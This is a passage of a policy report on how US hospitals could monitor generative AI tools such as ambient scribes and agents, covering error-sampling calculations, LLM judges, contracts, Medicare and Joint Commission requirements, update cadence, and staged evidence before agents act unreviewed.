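| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Negative ratings | 22 | 100 |

The pilot physicians were volunteers who knew the project team was watching, so Griot and colleagues expected them to give more feedback than doctors would in routine use. A busy doctor has little reason to rate an answer that seems good enough.

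If 2% of the answers to the 20,225 messages sent in routine use had contained a serious error, there would have been about 400 such answers, four times the number of negative ratings. Even if every negative rating concerned a serious error, three-quarters of those errors would have gone unreported. The trend in complaints is just as unreliable. If the error rate had doubled while the share of errors that users reported fell to a sixth of its earlier level, complaints would have dropped by two-thirds.

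The ratings can mislead. One physician in the pilot rated an answer positively but commented that it described an eye operation incorrectly. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to review a sample of conversations or use a second model to look for unsafe answers.

The hospital handles model updates more carefully. Before an update, staff test the new model on medical exam questions and their own standard tasks. A group of physicians then uses it with real patients for a set period, and the hospital releases or rejects it on their advice. The hospital also records which version produced each answer, so staff can trace a later complaint to the right version.

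### How many notes a hospital would need to review

Random sampling avoids the problem of who chooses to report. Suppose serious errors in a hospital's AI-drafted notes rise from 2% to 4% after an update. The hospital compares a random sample from before the update with one from after it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of notes it needs in each sample is

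n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, the answer is about 1,140 notes in each period.

No one has published how long it takes to check a note against a recording or transcript of the visit, so the table uses an assumed time of ten minutes.

| Serious errors rise from 2% to | Notes to review in each period | Reviewers' time per period |
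|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,820 | 640 hours |
| 4% | 1,140 | 190 hours |
| 6% | 370 | 62 hours |
| 10% | 130 | 22 hours |

Reviewing 1,140 notes every quarter, at ten minutes a note, would take about 40% of one person's working time. At $75 an hour, that comes to $57,000 a year for one tool, over a third of the $150,000 that a hospital with 500 doctors might set aside from its scribe revenue. At five minutes a note, the cost would halve.

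The required sample size barely depends on the hospital's size. A clinician quoted in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* suggested auditing 10% of the images an AI tool reads. If the 500-doctor hospital audited 10% of its notes, it would check 750 a day, which would take 125 hours. A hospital with ten doctors would check about 900 a quarter, too few to detect a doubling reliably. Small hospitals would do better to pool their samples. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests a shared monitoring service for radiology AI, but so far only in simulation.

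The timing of the review matters as much as the sample size. If 500 doctors each wrote 15 notes a day, a rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 4% would add about 9,000 errors over a quarter of 60 working days. If the hospital first gave the new version to 50 doctors for two weeks, the same rise would add 150. Those doctors would write 7,500 notes, more than enough for a sample of 1,140. The hospital would need two or three full-time reviewers during that time, but it could stop the update before the other 450 doctors received it.

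False alarms add to the work. A hospital that ran this test every quarter on ten tools would expect two false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. Checking the running total every week would produce more, because each check is another chance for random variation to set off an alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a drop in performance, so that a hospital doesn't mistake a busy flu season for a failing model.

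### Using AI to check AI

A second language model, often called a judge, can read every note for a small fraction of the cost of a clinician. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that doctors in radiology often resist verifying AI results as they work. The paper instead uses a majority vote among several language models to decide whether a triage tool was right.

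Suppose a judge flags 80% of notes with a serious error and 5% of notes without one. In 10,000 notes with a 2% error rate, it would flag 650, of which 160 had a serious error. Clinicians could check the flagged notes in about 108 hours. If they instead checked a random sample of 1,140 notes, they would spend 190 hours and find about 23 errors. The judge is therefore much better than random sampling for finding individual errors to correct.

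The judge's scores are less reliable for measuring whether the scribe has got worse, because the judge can change too. Its developer may update it, or the hospital may revise its instructions.

| What happens | Notes with serious errors | Sound notes wrongly flagged | Total flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 5% | 650 |
| The scribe gets worse | 4% | 5% | 800 |
| The judge gets worse | 2% | 6.5% | 797 |

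A hospital that saw flags rise from 650 to 800 could not tell from the total whether the scribe or the judge had changed. It might withdraw a good scribe update, or wrongly blame the judge and leave a faulty scribe in use.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes repeatedly running the judge on a fixed set of notes that people have already labeled. A change in the scribe cannot affect those notes, so a change in the results must come from the judge. The method also uses statistical tests that remain valid however often staff look at the data.

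*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the fixed set cannot show whether the judge still works on the hospital's current patients. Clinicians therefore also need to review fresh cases, including notes the judge accepted, since reviewing only the flagged notes would never reveal what it missed.

The judge may miss some errors however stable it is. If the speech software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the scribe's note will match the transcript, and a judge that compares the two will find nothing wrong. Adding more judges would not help if they all read the same transcript. The clinicians who check fresh cases therefore need to listen to some of the original recordings.

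*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends keeping the judge model on a fixed version, testing any update before using it, and recalibrating regularly, for example every quarter. It also recommends measuring how often experts agree with each other before measuring how often the judge agrees with them. If two doctors agree on only 85% of notes, a judge that agrees with one of them 85% of the time may be doing as well as anyone could.

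There is little evidence that LLM judges work in hospitals. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that most studies used archived cases, and suggested silent trials as the next step. Once a judge can block a note or send it back, it is another clinical tool that the hospital has to validate and monitor.

### Who acts on a warning

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between developers, who track drift and stability, and hospitals, which watch for safety problems in their own workflow. It compares monitoring to the way hospitals review their doctors' work. Hospitals typically review newly appointed doctors closely and established ones less often, so they could treat each model update like a new appointment, with close review for the first weeks and smaller samples after that.

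Dividing monitoring between hospitals and vendors fails if neither side shares its data. Hospitals can see patients' records but often not the model, and a vendor may know that it changed the model without learning what happened to patients. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of updates and access to logs, and give the hospital the right to return to the previous version while it investigates. Without that right, a hospital that detects a bad update may have to choose between using the faulty version and switching the tool off.

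Through the end of 2028, most US hospitals will probably monitor generative AI mainly through staff complaints, usage counts and vendors' automated checks. Reviewing random samples of the AI's output costs money every quarter, and mostly reveals problems with a tool the hospital has already bought. This forecast would be wrong if a national survey by then found that more than half of the hospitals using ambient scribes had clinicians check a random sample of notes at least every quarter. That could happen if a payer or accreditor required such reviews, or after a well-publicized injury that earlier sampling would have prevented.

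## The points in a rollout where checks can be required

Most hospitals probably won't pay clinicians to read random samples of AI output unless someone requires it. Medicare can attach conditions to its payments, accreditors can set standards, hospitals can write terms into contracts, and courts can award damages for harm. Each has influence at some stages of a rollout and very little at others.

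### Bargaining power comes early and knowledge comes late

A hospital has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract, when it can still buy something else. Its influence shrinks after go-live, as staff reorganize their work around the software, but it also learns more about the software by using it. Michigan's researchers needed thousands of their own patients' records to show how weak the first Epic sepsis model was, and VA staff could not report that the new EHR was losing orders until they were using it.

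A hospital can't list an AI scribe's faults before using it, but it can agree with the vendor in advance on later checks. The contract can fix how many notes the hospital will review, what error rate counts as failure, and whether the vendor must then refund the fee or restore the previous version. The federal government could have used its bargaining power this way with electronic health records. Between 2011 and 2015, while hospitals still wanted HITECH money, it could have made reporting of software-related injuries a condition of payment.

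Hospitals that buy AI together with an EHR have less room to bargain. Penn State Health, a six-hospital system, is replacing its Oracle EHR with Epic and contracted for all of Epic's AI tools before it could try them on its own patients in its own EHR. It can still choose when to turn on each tool, and is now deciding which to start at go-live and which to leave until later, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Penn State Health is adopting Epic’s entire AI suite*. For AI inside an EHR, checks are becoming more useful when a hospital turns on a tool than when it buys one.

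### What each stage could require

The table covers one generative AI tool, such as an ambient scribe. The costs are rough and assume reviewers are paid $75 an hour. The last column is an inference about the United States through 2028.

| Stage | Who could require a check | The check | Cost | EHR-era equivalent | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | FDA for devices, buyers for other tools | A log of hazards and test results | Vendor's staff time, spread over all customers | Usability tests with no minimum score | Poor outside FDA review |
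| Certification | ONC | Secret test cases and facts about the model | Vendor's compliance budget | Yes, but vendors knew the test | Poor |
| Purchase | Hospital | Contract terms on testing, updates and logs | Lawyers' time | Rare, and some contracts hid faults | Good for large systems, poor for small ones |
| Configuration and go-live | Accreditor or hospital | Simulation or silent trial on the installed version | $750 for a ten-hour simulation, $19,000 for a six-month silent trial | Leapfrog's voluntary test | Fair |
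| Routine use | Medicare or accreditor | Quarterly review of a random sample | $57,000 a year | A yearly self-assessment, added late | Fair for a yes-or-no report, poor for published error rates |
| Update | Hospital or ONC | Release to a few doctors first, with a sample review | $14,000 per update | Almost none | Fair at large systems, poor as a rule |

Checking a product at certification takes the least testing, because one test serves every customer. But certification is among the least promising stages, since ONC is withdrawing its requirements on model cards and risk management. Development is getting harder to supervise because hospitals are becoming developers. Epic planned to let hospitals build AI agents without help from its staff starting in October 2026, and a hospital that builds its own agent has no outside buyer asking for test results.

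Go-live checks catch faults that no vendor could find. In *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails*, Lubell describes an AI agent at Rush University System for Health in Chicago that gave out old clinic hours. The agent correctly repeated the published hours, but these ran two or three days behind because clinics emailed changes to the marketing department, which then emailed the website's provider. The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits hospitals, similarly warns that fitting AI into existing workflows can lead to errors even when the FDA has approved the product.

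The simplest go-live requirement would be to delay AI tools until three months after the EHR starts. Many health systems start Epic everywhere on one day, and a technology chief quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Rip the Band-Aid off’* said Epic recommends a single platform from the start. If AI tools start the same day, a hospital that sees more medication errors can't tell whether the EHR or the AI caused them. The delay would make the cause clearer, but it would require a second round of training, which a small hospital may not be able to afford.

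Duke University's health system shows what an academic center can do to check AI tools in routine use. Its innovation institute, DIHI (2026), checked 8,924 outputs of a tool that summarizes heart and chest intensive care patients for the next shift. Another of its tools writes discharge notes on patients' social needs and had covered 13,491 hospitalizations. Clinicians' average quality scores for those notes stayed above 4.75 out of 5, but some notes could still be dangerous. If 99% of notes scored 4.8 and 1% scored 1, the average would be 4.76.

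### Medicare payment conditions

The HITECH payments have ended, but the penalties continue. A hospital that fails CMS's Promoting Interoperability Program, the successor to meaningful use, loses three-quarters of that year's increase in its Medicare rates. For a hospital with $100 million in Medicare inpatient revenue and a 3% increase, that is $2.25 million. A hospital that fails Medicare's separate quality reporting program loses a quarter of the increase (CMS, 2026), or $750,000 in this example.

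HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) explains that a hospital currently needs at least 80 points and must also meet several requirements that earn no points. One of these is the SAFER Guides measure, which is based on ONC's checklists of recommended practices for running an EHR safely, on subjects such as order entry, patient identification and outages. Each year the hospital attests that it has assessed itself against the guides, but it doesn't have to show that it follows them. ONC published the guides in 2014, and CMS added them to the program only in 2022, when nearly every hospital already had an EHR.

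Other Medicare measures show how much stronger, or weaker, a condition can be:

- From 2027, hospitals must report whether they record the identification codes of implanted devices in the EHR. A hospital that answers "no" still meets the requirement.
- From 2028, hospitals must have requested at least one insurer's approval electronically. A hospital that answers "no" faces the penalty.
- New measures of harm to patients, such as blood clots after surgery, are optional for two years and then mandatory. In the first mandatory year, CMS publishes the results only on a site meant for researchers.

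A condition for AI could follow the second model and require hospitals to report whether they had reviewed a random sample of output from at least one generative tool. At $57,000 a year, the review would cost far less than the penalty. Publishing error rates could backfire because the hospitals that checked most carefully would report the most errors, so CMS could publish only whether each hospital had done the review, at least for the first few years.

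Even a yes-or-no attestation carries some legal risk. The government's case against eClinicalWorks rested on false claims for HITECH money, and a hospital that falsely attested to reviewing its AI could face a similar case.

The main obstacle is that CMS is requiring less of hospitals. Its 2026 rule also dropped their attestations about ONC's direct review and surveillance of certified products, two of the few federal checks on EHR software after its sale. Most commenters welcomed the reduced paperwork. The program concerns certified EHR technology, so CMS might need another legal basis to cover AI bought separately.

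### The Joint Commission's certification

The Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 health care organizations and programs. Hospitals have a strong reason to meet its standards because Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that they meet federal requirements. In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible AI.

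Their joint guidance followed in September 2025. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, hospitals should validate tools regularly, name the people responsible for monitoring, and discuss that responsibility with vendors during purchasing. The guidance also encourages voluntary reporting of AI safety events, with the sender's identity concealed.

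In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a voluntary certification. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. CHAI published playbooks to help organizations prepare, including guidance on overseeing vendors. The training requirement addresses a gap. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites a survey of 2,240 nurses in which only 8% said their employer had a clear AI strategy.

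Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that an organization needs some type of registry of the AI products it uses and must track changes to them. This record-keeping may be the most useful part, because many hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether they had tested their predictive models, and a hospital can't test or monitor a tool it has lost track of.

The certification's weakness is that it judges the organization and not its tools. The officials considered prescribing who should sit on an AI committee, but dropped the idea because the chief operating officer of a small hospital may also handle maintenance. That is a good reason not to dictate job titles, but the officials also let each organization decide how to monitor, so one hospital might review a thousand notes a quarter and another only twenty. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey network,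 became the first health system to earn the certification, within two months of its launch. It probably already had most of the required committees and policies.

The first national requirement will most likely be an AI registry. By the end of 2028, the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation standards will probably require hospitals to have one, and CMS will probably not yet have made any AI check a condition of payment.

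### Contracts and liability

In a purchase contract, a hospital can require checks that no regulator requires. Besides setting the terms on updates and logs that monitoring depends on, it can withhold payment until the tool passes a test on the hospital's own patients. It can also keep the contract short, which makes a bad choice cheaper to undo and restores some bargaining power at each renewal. MedStar Health, in Maryland, has signed shorter contracts with other vendors while it waits to see how quickly Epic's tools mature. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras meant to prevent falls at Renown.

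Some hospitals can't negotiate with vendors. Becker's Hospital Review (2025) reported that Epic does not negotiate prices, and a vendor with fixed prices has little reason to write special safety terms for one rural hospital. Small hospitals could do better by adopting a standard set of AI clauses together, for example through the groups that already buy supplies for them.

Liability could give vendors and hospitals a reason to test even when no rule requires it. It did little to encourage testing of EHRs, partly because contracts often had "hold harmless" clauses, which left hospitals and clinicians to deal with claims even when the software was at fault. The AMA's policy on AI would put liability on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. Developers of autonomous systems would accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. An organization would be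 liable for the resulting harm if it made doctors use a tool in a way that kept them from reducing its risks.

Suppose an AI scribe invents a drug allergy and a doctor signs the note. The vendor knows how often the scribe invents facts, the hospital decides how much time doctors have for checking, and only the doctor knows what the patient said. If the hospital's schedule left doctors only a few seconds to check each note, much of the blame would fall on the hospital under the AMA's principle. But courts don't have to follow that principle, and the doctor's signature is still the easiest evidence for a lawyer to cite.

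Liability also works only if someone connects the injury to the software, which is unlikely for most errors in notes. It should work better for AI agents. If no doctor approved an order, the vendor and the hospital can't blame the doctor for missing the error, and the agent's log may show what happened. Insurers could then ask for evidence of testing before covering an agent.

### Whether early requirements freeze bad designs

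Critics of meaningful use argue that vendors spent the program's years building the features the government had listed and had little time left to make them usable. Early AI requirements could cause the same problem. Suppose a 2027 rule required clinicians to sign every AI draft. If hospitals learned by 2029 that they caught more errors by having a second model check the drafts and reviewing a random sample, doctors would still have to click through every draft.

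Federal rules also take effect slowly. CMS adopted the measure on electronic approval requests in 2024 and will require it from 2028, a gap long enough for about 16 quarterly EHR updates. Some commenters warned that tools for testing one specified technical version appeared only in June 2026, and that most hospitals would not be using that version until late 2027 or 2028.

It is best to require a result and leave the design open. Leapfrog's test does not prescribe how an EHR should stop a dangerous order, so a hospital can show a warning or remove the option altogether. A rule could likewise require each hospital to know, within a stated margin, how often its AI-drafted notes contain a serious error. That rule would work for any AI scribe, and would still apply if the underlying model changed.

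This reply only partly answers the objection. Someone has to define a serious error, and a poor definition can also become permanent. Small hospitals also find it harder to produce a measured result than to complete a checklist, which is partly why the Joint Commission kept its standards loose. An expiry date would help. CMS does retire old measures, including two on the exchange of patient records that end in 2029, but a rule that lapsed unless CMS renewed it would end even if no one remembered to remove it. The objection is strong against rules that require specific functions, but it is fairly weak against rules that require a count.

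### Updates

Hospitals no longer have months to prepare for a major EHR upgrade. *A ‘blistering’ pace*, a Becker's Hospital Review report from Epic's August 2026 users' meeting, relays Epic's statement that it now produces more features for each quarterly update than it once did in 18 months, which is more than six times the old pace. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, the company had more than 150 AI features in development for the year.

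Mass General Brigham validated the revised sepsis model over five and a half months. One of its technology leaders now says it is "literally impossible to keep up" with the updates. Rebecca Mishuris, its chief health information officer, said her team could once set aside an unsatisfactory feature for a year, but now has to revisit it after about three months.

*Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the health system plans to introduce the features gradually, with clinical oversight. Parkview Health in Indiana instead gave 18 generative features to all its providers at once in October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*. Parkview's providers got any benefits sooner, but Parkview can no longer compare providers who have a feature with those who don't, as Memorial Health still can.

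Holding features back does not make them affordable to check. Reviewing a quarterly sample for each of 50 features would take about 20 full-time reviewers and cost $2.85 million a year. Simulating each feature for ten hours would cost $37,500 in total. A hospital could simulate all 50 and review quarterly samples only for the five or so whose errors could reach a patient before anyone noticed, for about $320,000 in the first year.

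UW Health in Wisconsin saves its most thorough reviews for new features and speeds up reviews of those that resemble ones it has approved. This is sensible, but similar features can fail in different ways. A chart summary that works for a yearly checkup may leave out something vital for a patient coming from intensive care. The faster review is safer if "similar" means the same model, the same kind of patient and the same consequence of an error.

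The same update is a much heavier burden for a small hospital. Jefferson Health, a large Philadelphia-based system, has had an AI center since 2022, which evaluated Epic's starter kit of chart summaries, message replies and coding tools, according to AMA's *On health AI, Jefferson Health moves quickly—but with care*. CGH Medical Center in Sterling, Illinois, has 99 beds. It is one of the smallest organizations with its own Epic system, according to Health Data Management's *Small Illinois facility rolls out Epic and pursues AI benefits*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois hospital goes live with Epic* reports that CGH introduced AI summaries and drafting tools along with the new EHR.

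A small hospital would need about as large a sample as a big one, so it would pay much more per doctor. The $57,000 annual cost is $114 per doctor at a hospital with 500 doctors, or 4% of what UCSF's doctors gained from a scribe. At a hospital with 30 doctors, it is $1,900 each, or 62%. A sensible rule would not make the smaller hospital do this alone. The technology chief at UW Medicine in Seattle wants the industry to evaluate new tools together, and Epic, as the vendor, is in the best position to organize that. It could release each AI update to a few dozen volunteer hospitals first, have outside reviewers check a pooled sample, and publish the result before releasing the update to everyone else.

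Epic's current incentives favor speed. Its voluntary Honor Roll program pays health systems that adopt its recommended practices and latest features, and 64 US systems qualified in 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *10 Epic updates in 30 days*. This resembles the federal meaningful use program, except that the vendor pays. Epic could use the same program to reward hospitals that test features and share their findings.

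### Action without review

An EHR carries out orders that a person has signed. AI agents could carry out orders without that signature, and the EHR transition offers no direct precedent for this. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, August 2026) reported that 3% of health systems had deployed agents.

Most of the agents in use do not treat patients. At Advocate Health, an agent summarizes a patient's history so that a pharmacist can verify a drug order, according to HLTH (2026). At Atlantic Health, an agent that calls patients before colonoscopies cut no-shows and cancellations by 40% in 30 days. Ochsner Health was the first health system to use Epic's Ergo Visit, which drafts orders while listening to the doctor and patient talk.

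The next step is an agent that handles the visit itself. Diaz (2026), in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, reports that Epic sees such agents as a way to reduce appointment delays. Reducing delays is the strongest argument for removing review, because a six-week wait for a visit can harm a patient too. But the argument depends on the agent recognizing when a visit isn't routine, such as when a patient who wants a refill mentions new chest pain.

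The refusals that Bruce reported from hospital technology chiefs are one limit on such uses. But a hospital's refusal protects only its own patients, and it may not last if competitors adopt the same uses without visible harm.

States can also permit AI to act without a doctor's review. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that allows the company Doctronic to renew some prescriptions by AI. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI could renew prescriptions in that class without individual review. The design is good because the state specified the evidence it required before it removed the reviewer. But 250 is a small number. An AI that made a serious error in one renewal out of 200 on average would have a 29% chance of making none in the first 250. Checking 3,000 renewals at two minutes each would take 100 hours and cost $7,500, which a company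 planning to renew prescriptions for a whole state could easily afford.

The steps below are a proposal for hospitals, accreditors and states. Each one requires the evidence from the step before it.

| What the AI does | Evidence that should come first |
|---|---|
| Drafts text that a clinician signs | A simulation on the installed version, and 300 real drafts with no more serious errors than clinicians' own notes |
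| Prepares orders that a clinician approves | A trace of every type of order to its destination, and planted errors to measure how many the clinicians catch |
| Acts, and a clinician reviews each action within hours | 3,000 prepared orders with a serious error rate no higher than clinicians', as judged by reviewers who don't know who wrote each order |
| Acts, and clinicians review only a sample | A randomized comparison with usual care at several hospitals, and a drill in which staff do the work with the agent off |

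The third step should cover only actions that staff can reverse before harm occurs, such as a booking or a renewal that the pharmacy has not yet filled. The standard at every step is the clinicians' own error rate. If doctors made a serious error in 0.2% of renewals, an equally accurate agent would make about six serious errors in 3,000 renewals, and a rule that allowed none would exclude it for no good reason.

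A small hospital can't run the randomized comparison, so the vendor would have to arrange it and a state or accreditor would have to require it. Each hospital can run the drill itself. Once a quarter, it could turn the agent off for a day and have staff book visits and renew prescriptions. If they can't keep up, the hospital should add staff before it gives the agent more patients.
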